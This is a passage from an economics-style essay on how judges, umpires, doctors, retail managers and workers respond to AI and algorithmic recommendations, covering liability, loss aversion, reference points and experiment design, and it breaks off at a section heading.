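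Fear of being overruled does not easily explain this direction either. Blum (2026), in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, reports that the system overturned 54% of challenged calls in its first season and that catchers' challenges succeeded far more often than batters'. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, catchers and pitchers were also more likely to challenge it, doing so roughly 31–65% of the time, compared with 19–30% for batters. Since catchers and pitchers contest "ball" calls, a mistaken "ball" was more likely to be reversed than a mistaken "strike". An umpire who wanted to avoid reversals should have called more doubtful pitches strikes, but umpires called fewer.

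A simpler possible explanation is that umpires moved their boundary because they were learning a new strike zone. The league had redefined the zone as a rectangle 17 inches wide, running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Lee and colleagues adjusted for differences between the old and new definitions, but every umpire started using the new zone and the challenge system in the same season, so they caution that either change, or both, could be responsible.

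Almog and colleagues also cite a study of the same system by Michopoulos and colleagues (2026), *Avoiding Being Caught*, whose title points to the harm of being exposed. People caught making an error in public worry about how they look, and this kind of worry can also affect whether people use AI advice at all.

The new definition of the strike zone has less effect on the calls that follow a reversal, because the zone stays the same throughout a game. After the system changed a ball to a strike, umpires moved their boundary outward for the rest of that game compared with their calls after an unsuccessful challenge (p = 0.014). They tended to move it inward after the system changed a strike to a ball, but that result could be chance (p = 0.145). The changes appeared mainly at the edge of the zone where the umpire had made the mistake, and Lee and colleagues could no longer detect them at the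 start of the umpire's next game.

The adjustment faded, which fits a brief correction or temporary caution better than an umpire permanently learning where the edge was. However, the estimates for the next game are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect.

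## Doctors who depart from AI advice: blame and liability

Tennis officials learn within seconds whether a call was wrong, but a doctor who overrules an AI may not find out until a lawsuit years later, when a lawyer can show the jury what the AI recommended. The doctor also sees the recommendation before deciding, so it can become the reference point.

### What each outcome costs the doctor

Suppose an AI reads a scan and recommends for or against a follow-up test. Testing is the safe option. A miss is skipping the test when the patient is ill, and a false alarm is testing a healthy patient.

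| | Doctor turns out right | Doctor turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice | No cost | c_M or c_F, perhaps reduced because the AI was wrong too |
| Rejects the advice | No cost | c_M + Δ_M or c_F + Δ_F |

Malpractice law fits this table fairly well. A patient who was not harmed has no grounds to sue, so a doctor who rejects the advice and turns out to be right pays no damages.

The law is less clear about doctors who turn out to be wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, a clinician who follows an incorrect recommendation may be liable for misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. If both errors carried equal liability, the law would add no extra penalty for rejecting the advice. There are few real cases to go by. The review cites a September 2026 report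 that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

Doctors see risks in both following AI advice and departing from it. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians, all of whom worried that relying on an AI uncritically could amount to negligence. One was also concerned about having to document whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation. A written rejection gives the patient's lawyer evidence after a miss, which raises Δ_M. Writing it also takes time, whatever the outcome.

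### Agreement with the AI or with standard care

A jury could compare the doctor's decision with the AI's advice or with standard care, the treatment that doctors customarily give. If the jury considered only standard care, the advice could change the doctor's beliefs but not the doctor's liability for each error.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested both comparisons on a representative sample of US adults. Each participant read one version of a case in which an AI recommended a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor gave either the recommended dose or the other one, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The analysis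 included the 1,356 participants who passed comprehension checks.

| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Following the AI's advice raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the patient received, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whatever the AI advised. Participants therefore used both reference points, and gave the AI's advice nearly twice as much weight as standard care.

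When the AI recommends the nonstandard dose, a doctor who rejects the advice gains 0.68 points for giving standard care but loses 1.22 for disagreeing with the AI. Tobia and colleagues consider the net loss of 0.54 small and conclude that rejecting unusual advice does not protect a doctor from blame.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German participants because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, instead of on a lay jury. Averaging over the relevant pairs of ratings gives the effect of each comparison:

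| Participants | Number | Gain from agreeing with the AI | Gain from standard care |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 1,356 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| US adults, 2023 | 1,202 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| German adults | 1,358 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| German doctors | 248 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

(The article prints one of the German doctors' ratings as 60.07 on the 7-point scale. The differences it reports imply 6.07.)

Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern among US adults as in 2020, but the effect of agreeing with the AI was only about a third as large. German laypeople gave more weight to standard care than to the AI. German doctors seemed to do the opposite, although the sample of doctors was small.

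Neither experiment included a doctor without an AI, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether jurors blame a doctor more for rejecting advice or less for following it. The same ambiguity arose with cover for judges in Kentucky. The harsher ratings may also have a cause unrelated to reference points. The advice turned out to be right whenever the doctor in the story rejected it, and participants may have taken the advice as evidence of what a careful doctor would have done.

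If jurors use both standard care and the AI's advice as reference points, standard care reduces the effect of the advice. Suppose a doctor assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm and 4 to a miss, and contradicting the AI adds 2 to the loss from a miss. With no other penalty, a recommendation to test lowers the doctor's threshold for testing from 20% to 1/(1 + 6), or 14%. If testing is also standard care, and departing from it adds another 2 to the loss from a miss, the threshold is already 14% before the AI recommends anything. A recommendation to test then lowers it only to 1/(1 + 8), or 11%.

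The law could also make the AI's advice the standard of care. *Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) models a doctor's decision whether to use an AI under two liability schemes. In the prevailing scheme, the AI's output helps to enforce the existing standard of care. In the alternative, the output becomes the new standard, so a doctor who contradicts the AI also departs from standard care.

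### Missing what the AI found

Both doses in the chemotherapy story harmed the patient, so the ratings do not distinguish a miss from a false alarm. A radiology experiment measures Δ_M more directly. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which was led by Michael Bernstein and had more than 1,300 participants. The participants considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it.

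Participants blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality that the AI had flagged than for missing the same abnormality without an AI, according to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal. The article suggests that people may have unrealistically high expectations of AI. If so, telling jurors how often the AI raises false alarms should reduce the blame.

In a second experiment, announced in March 2026 in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice.

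The AI's advice, the radiologist's conclusion and the harm were the same in both versions. Jurors who only compared the outcome with what would have happened if the radiologist had followed the advice would have judged both versions the same way. The gap of 22 percentage points suggests that jurors also cared how much attention the radiologist had given the case.

In the extreme case, liability is the only harm a doctor counts from a miss, and it rises in proportion to the share of jurors who find fault. If a miss is then four times as bad as a false alarm after two readings, it is 4 × 75/53, or 5.7, times as bad after one, and the threshold falls from 20% to 15%. The real effect is probably smaller, since many misses never lead to a claim and many claims settle before trial.

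These results suggest what incentives jurors might create, but not how doctors respond to them. AJMC (2026) lists as a limitation that the experiment cannot predict real outcomes. It is also unknown whether a second reading reduces blame when the AI misses the abnormality too.

### Why one-sided liability leads to extra tests

A missed cancer can cause lasting harm for which a court can award damages. An unnecessary test costs money, causes worry and may lead to a biopsy, but the patient might never find out that it was unnecessary. A missed disease is therefore much more likely to bring a lawsuit, so in medicine Δ_M can be large while Δ_F is close to zero.

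With Δ_M = 4 and Δ_F = 0, the thresholds are the same as for a judge who faces criticism only for misses, so the doctor orders extra tests for flagged patients with a risk between 11% and 20%. Testing 100 patients with a 15% risk finds 15 cases of disease and produces 85 false alarms. A designer who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm would accept at most 60 false alarms to avoid 15 misses, so the extra tests raise the expected loss by 25.

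Across the affected range, there are between four and eight false alarms for each disease found. If fear of a lawsuit raised Δ_M to 16, the threshold would be 1/21, or just under 5%, and there would be 20 false alarms for each disease found among the least risky patients tested. Misses would keep falling as Δ_M rose, so a hospital that counted only missed diseases would conclude that the AI was working well.

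The number of extra tests also depends on how often the AI flags a scan. A developer might make an AI more sensitive by having it flag borderline scans, but each additional flag is one more result that is risky for the doctor to contradict. A system that gave no answer on those scans would avoid this problem.

Scans that the AI clears could help researchers separate fear of lawsuits from loss aversion, as "release" recommendations could for judges. After an all-clear, a loss-averse doctor would skip some tests that the designer would want, while a doctor who fears only being sued for missing a diagnosis after rejecting the advice would not. As with judges, the comparison is complicated because following the AI's advice might also give the doctor some protection from blame.

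### What radiologists did with AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how doctors use an AI's predictions. They had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients from chest X-rays, using 324 records from Stanford. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and in some experimental conditions they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, or both. The AI gave a probability for each disease but did not recommend an action. For each patient, the radiologists gave their own probabilities and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues compared these answers with the average opinion of five specialists.

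The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when it was unsure. Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of information:

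log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(own odds).

A radiologist who correctly weighs the AI's prediction (b) and their own assessment (d) has b = d = 1. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. For example, suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 20% and then sees a prediction that should multiply the odds by four. The probability should rise to 50%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to about 30%.

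Giving the AI too little weight wastes information but cannot by itself make decisions worse, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction. The harm came from a form of the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues model, in which the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence although it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose a disease affects 15% of patients, and a radiologist who has noticed a shadow on the X-ray puts its probability at 70%. The AI then gives 30%. Because that is twice the usual rate, the radiologist takes it as further evidence of disease and becomes more confident. But the AI's estimate already takes the shadow into account and is still lower than the radiologist's, so the radiologist should probably become less confident.

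In 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI's prediction as independent pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction. Seeing the prediction made these assessments less accurate, as the explanation implies.

Recommendation dependence explains little of this, because these radiologists gave the AI too little weight and the probabilities themselves were wrong.

Fear of liability might still distort the probabilities that doctors state. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although they should have lowered them. This could reflect a reluctance to rule out a disease after an AI has suggested it. Agarwal and colleagues tested an extreme version of this idea, in which radiologists report the higher of their own probability and the AI's. The results contradicted this version, because the radiologists lowered their estimates when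 the AI was confident that a disease was absent. A milder reluctance could still explain part of the increase.

The follow-up decisions could be more sensitive to changes in how radiologists weigh different errors. Agarwal and colleagues used these decisions to estimate how bad each radiologist considered a false positive relative to a missed disease. The median ratio was about one half, which corresponds to ordering follow-up when the probability of disease exceeds 33%. The middle half of the estimated thresholds ranged from 21% to 56%, so radiologists who agreed about a patient's risk could still make different decisions.

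However, they estimated one ratio per radiologist and disease, combining cases with and without the AI, so their estimates cannot show whether the AI changed the threshold. The same data could be used to test this. If radiologists who state a 25% probability recommend follow-up more often when the AI has predicted a high risk than when they have seen no prediction, the AI has changed something other than their beliefs. Follow-up decisions also got worse when the AI was unsure, and a change in the threshold could account for part of that.

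Any effect of liability would probably be larger in a hospital. The radiologists knew that the patients were past cases, so nobody could sue them over a mistake. Some could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the bonus did not significantly change their accuracy. They also received no worded recommendation, so they had a less obvious reference point than the doctors in the jury experiments.

### Would different liability rules help?

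Making doctors pay more for every mistake could encourage them to think for themselves. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models a platform that decides what share of the loss from an error the doctor bears. The doctor can quickly confirm the AI's answer, which is right 90% of the time, or make an independent diagnosis, which is right 95% of the time but takes more effort. An error costs 2,000 and the extra effort costs the doctor 60. With a liability share of θ, the independent diagnosis is worthwhile if

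θ × 2,000 × (0.95 − 0.90) > 60,

or θ > 0.60. Below that share, doctors confirm whatever the AI says. The platform's best choice is 0.40, because shifting liability to doctors is costly and quick confirmations shorten the queue. A platform might therefore not want the remedy even if it worked. Xiao chose these numbers so that both kinds of behaviour would be possible, and they do not come from measurements of a real platform.

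In this model every error carries the same liability, but the mock jurors blamed doctors more for errors made against the AI's advice. Suppose the AI's answer stays on record, so that an error in an independent diagnosis carries on average m times the usual liability. The condition becomes

θ × 2,000 × (0.10 − 0.05m) > 60.

With m = 1.2, the doctor must bear 75% of the loss before an independent diagnosis is worthwhile. With m = 1.4, the share rises to 100%, and for any higher m, no share is high enough. Raising liability across the board therefore does little to encourage independent diagnosis if rejecting the advice is much riskier than following it.

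Another approach is to penalize doctors for following bad advice. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, study one such penalty, based on a US rule against discrimination through clinical algorithms. In their model, a doctor is liable for following an incorrect recommendation for a patient from a disadvantaged group if the AI is less accurate for that group. A small penalty makes doctors use the AI less for these patients. A larger penalty leads the developer to make the AI more accurate for them, and doctors' use of it rises again. The model leaves out malpractice liability, so it does not show how the two kinds of liability would combine.

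In malpractice cases, such a penalty could remove doctors' incentive to follow the AI but make them more defensive overall. In the earlier example, Δ_M = 4 lowers the threshold to 11% after a recommendation to test. Adding 4 to the cost of a miss that follows the AI's all-clear also lowers the threshold after an all-clear from 20% to 11%. The advice then no longer changes the threshold, but the doctor orders too many tests whatever the AI recommends.

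Doctors could also respond by not consulting the AI at all. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes modelling by Tinglong Dai and colleagues in which doctors use AI less when they are unsure how to treat a patient, although one might expect them to use it most in those cases.

The more promising change is to make the doctor's loss from a miss the same whether or not the AI flagged the scan. Δ_M is then zero and the threshold returns to 20%. The doctor would still have a reason to read the advice, since ignoring useful information leads to more misses and each one still carries a loss of c_M.

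Courts would find this hard to apply, because jurors who know about the flag cannot easily disregard it. Courts could instead ask whether the decision was reasonable given everything the doctor knew, including the AI's advice. A doctor who had good grounds to put the risk at 15% would then not be liable for skipping the test. Courts would need a record of the doctor's reasons to judge this, and *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians write down their reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one. If only rejections needed a written reason, the extra paperwork would discourage doctors from rejecting recommendations.

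Even a neutral liability rule would not change doctors' private regret, so a doctor with λ = 2 would still order a test for any flagged patient whose risk is above 11%.

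## Clearance prices at a fashion retailer: when the reference point is not the advice

Recommendation dependence should make people follow advice too often, but people also ignore a lot of good advice. At the fashion retailer Zara, managers of the company's own stores overrode a pricing program's recommendations in 39% of decisions, and franchise managers did so in 54%, even though the program had raised revenue in a trial and the managers' incentive pay rose with revenue. Loss aversion could explain this only if the managers compared outcomes with something other than the program's recommendation.

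### How Zara's managers set prices

Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country sets the prices, usually once a week, and can lower a price but not raise it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied these decisions between 2010 and 2013, as Zara introduced a program that forecast demand and recommended prices to maximize revenue. In a 2008 trial in two countries, the program had increased clearance revenue by 5.8%.

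Before the program, managers usually cut a price if the stock would not sell out by the end of the sale. Suppose a store has 600 shirts left, sells 100 a week and has four weeks to go. The old rule calls for a price cut, because 200 shirts would be left over. But if the shirts are priced at €20 and would all sell only at €12, keeping the price brings in €8,000 and cutting it brings in €7,200. The program would recommend keeping the price and leaving 200 shirts unsold.

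In the winter 2010 sale, managers responded to the recommendations as follows:

| | Zara's own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 34 | 22 |
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

The program often recommended keeping a price and the manager cut it anyway. The median recommended cut was zero, while managers' median cut was 19.9%. The averages were closer, at 14.2% recommended and 17.7% actual.

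Managers were also more likely to overrule the program when stock was selling slowly, by about 0.9 percentage points for each extra week the stock would take to run out. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that managers were still using the old rule and describe this as status quo bias, a tendency to stick with what one already has or does.

The status quo in this case was the managers' habit rather than last week's price. If that price had been their reference point, loss aversion should have made them slow to cut it, but they cut prices more than the program recommended.

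The records do not include what each manager would have charged without the program, so some of the 61% may be cases where the manager's own choice happened to match the recommendation. Some of the overrides may also have been good decisions, since a manager might know about a local trend or holiday that the program did not account for.

### Adding last year's revenue to the screen

Zara changed the program's display twice to draw attention away from unsold stock. From summer 2011, the screen showed each manager's clearance revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at regular prices. Adherence in the franchises did not change significantly compared with Zara's own stores.

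In summer 2012, Zara added the manager's own figure from the same week a year earlier. Adherence in the franchises then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to Zara's own stores. It rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the program least, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some of that pattern could be regression to the mean, because managers with unusually low adherence in one period tend to have higher adherence in the next.

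Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think the comparison made the revenue figure easier to understand. But last year's figure is also a reference point. A manager behind it sees a loss, which may matter more to them than unsold clothes. Loss aversion could then have increased adherence by making managers care more about revenue, even if they never compared an outcome with what the program's price would have brought. If so, managers slightly behind last year's figure should have responded more than those slightly ahead, whereas a display that was only easier to read should have helped both groups equally.

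The estimate of 9.5 points is uncertain because Zara made both changes in every country at once. Managers of Zara's own stores, the comparison group, also saw the new screens and had asked for some of the changes. Any effect on them would make the estimate for the franchises too low.

### Loss aversion measured from the person's own plan

The model of McLaughlin and Spiess needs only one change to describe someone who resists advice: the person compares outcomes with what they planned to do before reading the recommendation. The two thresholds stay the same, but the plan now determines which one applies. Someone who planned the safe option switches to the risky one only below the lower threshold, c_F / (c_F + λc_M). Someone who planned the risky option stays with it up to the higher one, λc_F / (λc_F + c_M). The recommendation can still change p, the person's estimate of the risk. With c_F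 = c_M = 1 and λ = 2, the thresholds are:

| Reference point | Threshold after a "safe" recommendation | Threshold after a "risky" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A plan to choose "safe" | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A plan to choose "risky" | 2/3 | 2/3 |

At Zara, cutting the price is safe because the stock will sell, while keeping the price risks leaving stock unsold. Suppose a manager plans to cut the price, the program recommends keeping it, and the manager then estimates a 40% risk of a bad outcome. The expected loss is 0.4 from keeping the price and 0.6 from cutting it, so the manager should follow the program.

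But a manager who compares outcomes with the planned cut sees a 60% chance of a gain of 1 and a 40% chance of a loss that feels like 2. The average is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the manager cuts the price. If the reference point had been the recommendation, the threshold would have been 2/3 and the manager would have followed the recommendation.

To see how much this matters, we can return to the break-even example, in which the person's own probability of a bad outcome is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The person plans the safe option if that probability is above 50%. When a machine with accuracy a recommends the risky option instead, the person follows it only if their own probability was no higher than

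a / (a + (1 − a)λ).

If the machine is 80% accurate, this limit is 80% with λ = 1 and 67% with λ = 2. Overall adherence falls from 90% to 80%. With the recommendation as the reference point, the same λ would have raised adherence to 95%. The reference point also affects what the advice is worth:

| Machine accuracy | Value of advice, λ = 1 | Value, λ = 2, recommendation as reference point | Value, λ = 2, own plan as reference point |
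|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.028 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.010 | −0.013 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| 80% | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.072 |
| 90% | 0.160 | 0.158 | 0.153 |

A person with λ = 2 never abandons their own plan on the advice of a machine that is less than 67% accurate, so such a machine is worth nothing to them. It does no harm either, because they change the plan only when the evidence is stronger than the designer would require. With a more accurate machine, this person loses more of the advice's value than someone who uses the recommendation as the reference point, and more than twice as much at 80% accuracy.

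A fixed habit, unlike a plan made for each case, can make advice harmful. Suppose someone always compares outcomes with the safe option, and so chooses it only when the risk is above 1/3, with or without advice. Without advice, every case appears to have a 30% risk, so they take the risky option, for an expected loss of 0.3. A machine then separates the cases into two equal groups with risks of 20% and 40%. The person now chooses the safe option in the 40% group, where its expected loss is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the risky option. Their average loss rises from 0.3 to 0.4, although the machine's information is correct.

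Zara's records fit this kind of loss aversion but do not establish it. A manager who thinks unsold stock is twice as bad as lost revenue also has a threshold of 1/3, even without loss aversion (λ = 1). That manager would tend to cut prices too much but have no reason to keep them too high. Managers of Zara's own stores set a higher price than the program advised in 16.4% of decisions, so a dislike of leftover stock probably isn't the whole explanation. Attachment to their own plans could lead managers to price both above and below the advice, but so could private information.

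Effort may also explain why managers stuck with old habits. They had hundreds of prices to set each week, and could set fewer by merging price categories, which then had to keep the same price for the rest of the sale. With each additional category, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to overrule the program, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. A heavy workload might therefore lead some managers to fall back on a familiar shortcut and others to accept the program's recommendations.

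Hotel managers seem to keep existing prices. University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* describes a study by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, who found that hotel managers had difficulty adjusting room prices because they received so many recommendations. A manager with too little time to read the advice will appear attached to the status quo even if they are not loss averse.

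### Anchoring, misjudged weights and distrust

People can also follow advice too much or too little because they misjudge the probabilities. Anchoring can cause either error, since people may stay too close to whichever came first, the advice or their own estimate. Loss aversion relative to a plan also predicts that people will follow advice less after making a provisional judgment, because that judgment gives them a plan.

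In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw advice and then revised their forecast. When the advice came from a single source, they moved on average 41% of the way towards a personal AI's forecast and 44% of the way towards a human expert's. The two figures are similar, so participants seem to have been holding on to their own forecasts rather than avoiding machines. Moving 41% of the way is not necessarily a mistake, because if a person and an adviser are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the best forecast is halfway between their two forecasts.

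A researcher can separate anchoring from a reference effect by asking people for a probability as well as a decision, as in the experiment with radiologists.

People may also give advice the same weight in every case, even when their own information is much better in some cases than in others. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naïve advice weighting. Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products. A manager knows that a promotion will add 40 units to sales of the first product, and predicts 140. The manager has no special information about the second product and guesses 120. Averaging each prediction with the algorithm's gives 120 and 110, but the best predictions are 140 and 100. The manager follows the algorithm too closely for the first product and not closely enough for the second.

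Balakrishnan and colleagues asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and found that this habit raised prediction error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which information the algorithm used reduced error by 25%. In a third, encouraging them to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced error by 34%. Since better information about the algorithm helped, at least part of the error came from how people combined the evidence rather than from how bad errors felt.

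This also makes adherence rates hard to interpret. A manager who follows the algorithm too much for some products and too little for others could still follow it the right amount on average. An experiment therefore needs to record both how often people follow the advice and when they have useful private information.

Distrust is the more familiar explanation for ignoring advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites influential experiments in which people relied more on human judgment after seeing an algorithm make a mistake. It also cites a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an algorithm's advice after seeing it err.

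Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable, and it is a bias only if it is larger than the machine's record justifies. Suppose someone thinks a machine is equally likely to be 90% or 60% accurate, so its expected accuracy is 75%. After one error, the chance that it is the better machine falls from 50% to 20%, and its expected accuracy falls to 66%. If the person had already seen the machine's results in a thousand cases, one more error should barely change their estimate.

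Giving people some control may reduce distrust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its results even slightly. Zara's managers could change any recommended price, within the rules of the sale, but this control was not enough for franchise managers, who still overruled the program more than half the time.

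### Fear of looking dependent on AI

Judges and doctors may fear blame for overruling a machine, but other people worry about seeming to rely on one. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to identify blurred images. In each of 50 rounds, the worker chose one of 16 categories and then saw a recommendation from an AI that was 85% accurate. If the two differed, the worker could keep the original answer or switch to the AI's.

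A hiring specialist later rated the workers, and higher ratings improved their chances of a second job at double the pay. In one group, the specialist saw only each worker's accuracy. In the others, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see and that the ratings were supposed to reflect only their expected accuracy at the same task.

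When the specialist could see how much workers relied on the AI, workers switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about 10% longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their good track records did not remove the effect.

The workers seemed to fear that switching showed a lack of confidence. At the end of the task, each worker could choose a personal quality for the employer to mention in public feedback. The share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled when workers expected the feedback to reveal their use of AI.

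Workers whom Almog rehired from the groups with visible reliance also rated other workers. They penalized three additional switches slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on accuracy. This works as a flat cost of about one third of an error for following the AI. With equal error costs, a person who planned "safe" then accepts a "risky" recommendation only if

p ≤ (1 − 1/3) / 2 = 1/3.

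This threshold is the same as when λ = 2 and the reference point is the person's own plan. A researcher who saw only these decisions could not tell whether the person was loss averse or worried about appearances. Almog could distinguish these explanations because the experiment changed only what the specialist would see.

The effect occurs even when other people's opinions have no bearing on pay. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, a companion experiment, Almog found that people under this condition disregarded AI advice because of how they might look to others.

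### Checking less after reading advice

Advice can also change how much information people gather before they decide. Chen and colleagues guarantee that this change does not make decisions worse only when there are two possible conditions, but clearance pricing has many possible levels of demand. A manager who checks fewer sales reports after reading a recommendation could therefore make worse decisions.

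People might also check the wrong things. In an example with four conditions, Chen and colleagues find that advice can draw attention towards less important distinctions and away from those where a mistake would be most harmful. Unlike loss aversion, this shift in attention changes what people know when they decide, so a researcher could detect it by recording which information they look at.

### How to isolate a reference effect

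To test whether a recommendation becomes a reference point, an experiment must change the recommended option and nothing else. Participants need the same information about the risk, the same pay for each outcome and the same audience for their choices. None of the studies of judges, tennis officials, doctors or managers meets all these conditions. In Kentucky, for example, the risk levels stayed the same, but the law also gave judges political cover and required them to give a reason for overruling the recommendation.

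In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two portfolios, assigned at random, and could revise their original choice. Two AI models had produced the portfolios from the same product information, and one portfolio was much riskier than the other. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI but not which model had produced it.

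Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a scale from 0 for the cautious recommendation to 1 for the aggressive one. Participants who saw the aggressive recommendation chose portfolios that scored 0.37 higher on average. The recommendation caused this large difference even though everyone had seen the same facts about the products and faced the same incentives.

However, this may not be a reference effect. The aggressive portfolio might have changed participants' beliefs by leading them to conclude that the AI had good reason to expect high returns from risky products. Each participant had also already chosen a portfolio, which could have been the reference point instead of the recommendation.

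The revisions give some evidence about that second possibility. Someone who is loss averse relative to their original portfolio would leave it alone unless the advice was convincing enough, whereas someone who averages it with the recommendation would move part of the way. 19% of participants made no change. Among the rest, 95% moved towards the recommendation, on average by about half of the suggested adjustment. Most participants therefore behaved more like people averaging two opinions. The 19% could have been loss averse, satisfied with their first choice or unwilling to spend more time.

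A better experiment would tell participants the exact risk in each case, so that they could learn nothing about it from the recommendation. For instance, everyone might see a case with a 45% risk. One program would recommend "safe" whenever the risk is above 40%, and another only when it is above 50%, so the first would recommend "safe" in this case and the second "risky". The experimenter would assign each participant one of these programs at random, explain its rule, pay everyone the same for each outcome and keep their choices private.

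A person who only updates beliefs would make the same choice under both programs. With equal error costs and λ = 2, a person who uses the recommendation as the reference point would follow the label whenever the risk was between 33% and 67%. To test whether a prior plan matters, the experimenter could ask a random half of the participants to choose before they see the label. If the plan becomes the reference point, the label should have less effect on this group.

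The experimenter should also measure each person's λ in a separate task. If loss aversion is the cause, people with a higher λ should respond more strongly to the label, and those with λ below 1 should tend to choose against it. Raising every payoff tenfold would help to rule out a fixed reluctance to disagree, because that reluctance should matter much less when the payoffs are larger.

If λ is only 1.31, the thresholds are 43% and 57%, so the experiment would also need many cases with a risk close to 50%. If the risks were all 20% or 80%, it would find no effect even with a correct model.

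## Changing or withholding the advice: designs that lower the expected loss

A designer usually cannot make people less loss averse, but can choose which cases get a "release" recommendation, which get a "jail" recommendation and which get no recommendation. These choices affect how much the judge learns from the advice and how often the advice distorts a decision.

### Why the best recommendation is not the machine's own decision

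McLaughlin and Spiess show that having the program recommend whatever it would do if it decided alone is not the best rule for advising a judge, even one who is not loss averse. In the two-score example, a miss carries a loss of 4 and a false alarm a loss of 1, so under this rule the program would recommend releasing defendants whom it scores at 0.2 or lower.

Let m be the highest score at which the program recommends release. A judge with λ = 1 who knows the rule then has an expected loss of

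0.4 × (m² + (1 − m)²),

which is lowest at m = 0.5. With m = 0.2, the program would recommend jail for 80% of defendants, so the judge would learn little from the word "jail". An even split gives the judge more information. The program doesn't need to allow for the higher cost of a miss, because the judge does that when deciding.

| Program recommends release up to | Judge who knows the rule | Judge who takes the advice for the program's own decision | Clerk who always follows |
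|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.353 | 0.625 |

The judge alone has an expected loss of 0.40, so the rule that works best for an informed judge is a bad rule for a clerk. It also does worse than the obvious rule when a judge misunderstands it. A designer who cannot explain the rule to its users should probably have the program recommend its own decision.

Other sources of advice can also make the best recommendation differ from the adviser's own estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* models an adviser that expects the user to consult a personal AI as well, and shifts its recommendation to compensate. If the right answer is 100, the personal AI predicts 80 and the user averages the two forecasts, the adviser has to predict 120 for the average to be 100. Here too, anyone who takes the recommendation at face value will be misled. In an experiment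 with 69 participants, this kind of adjustment lowered the average error of their final forecasts but did not remove it.

### Recommending the over-followed option less often

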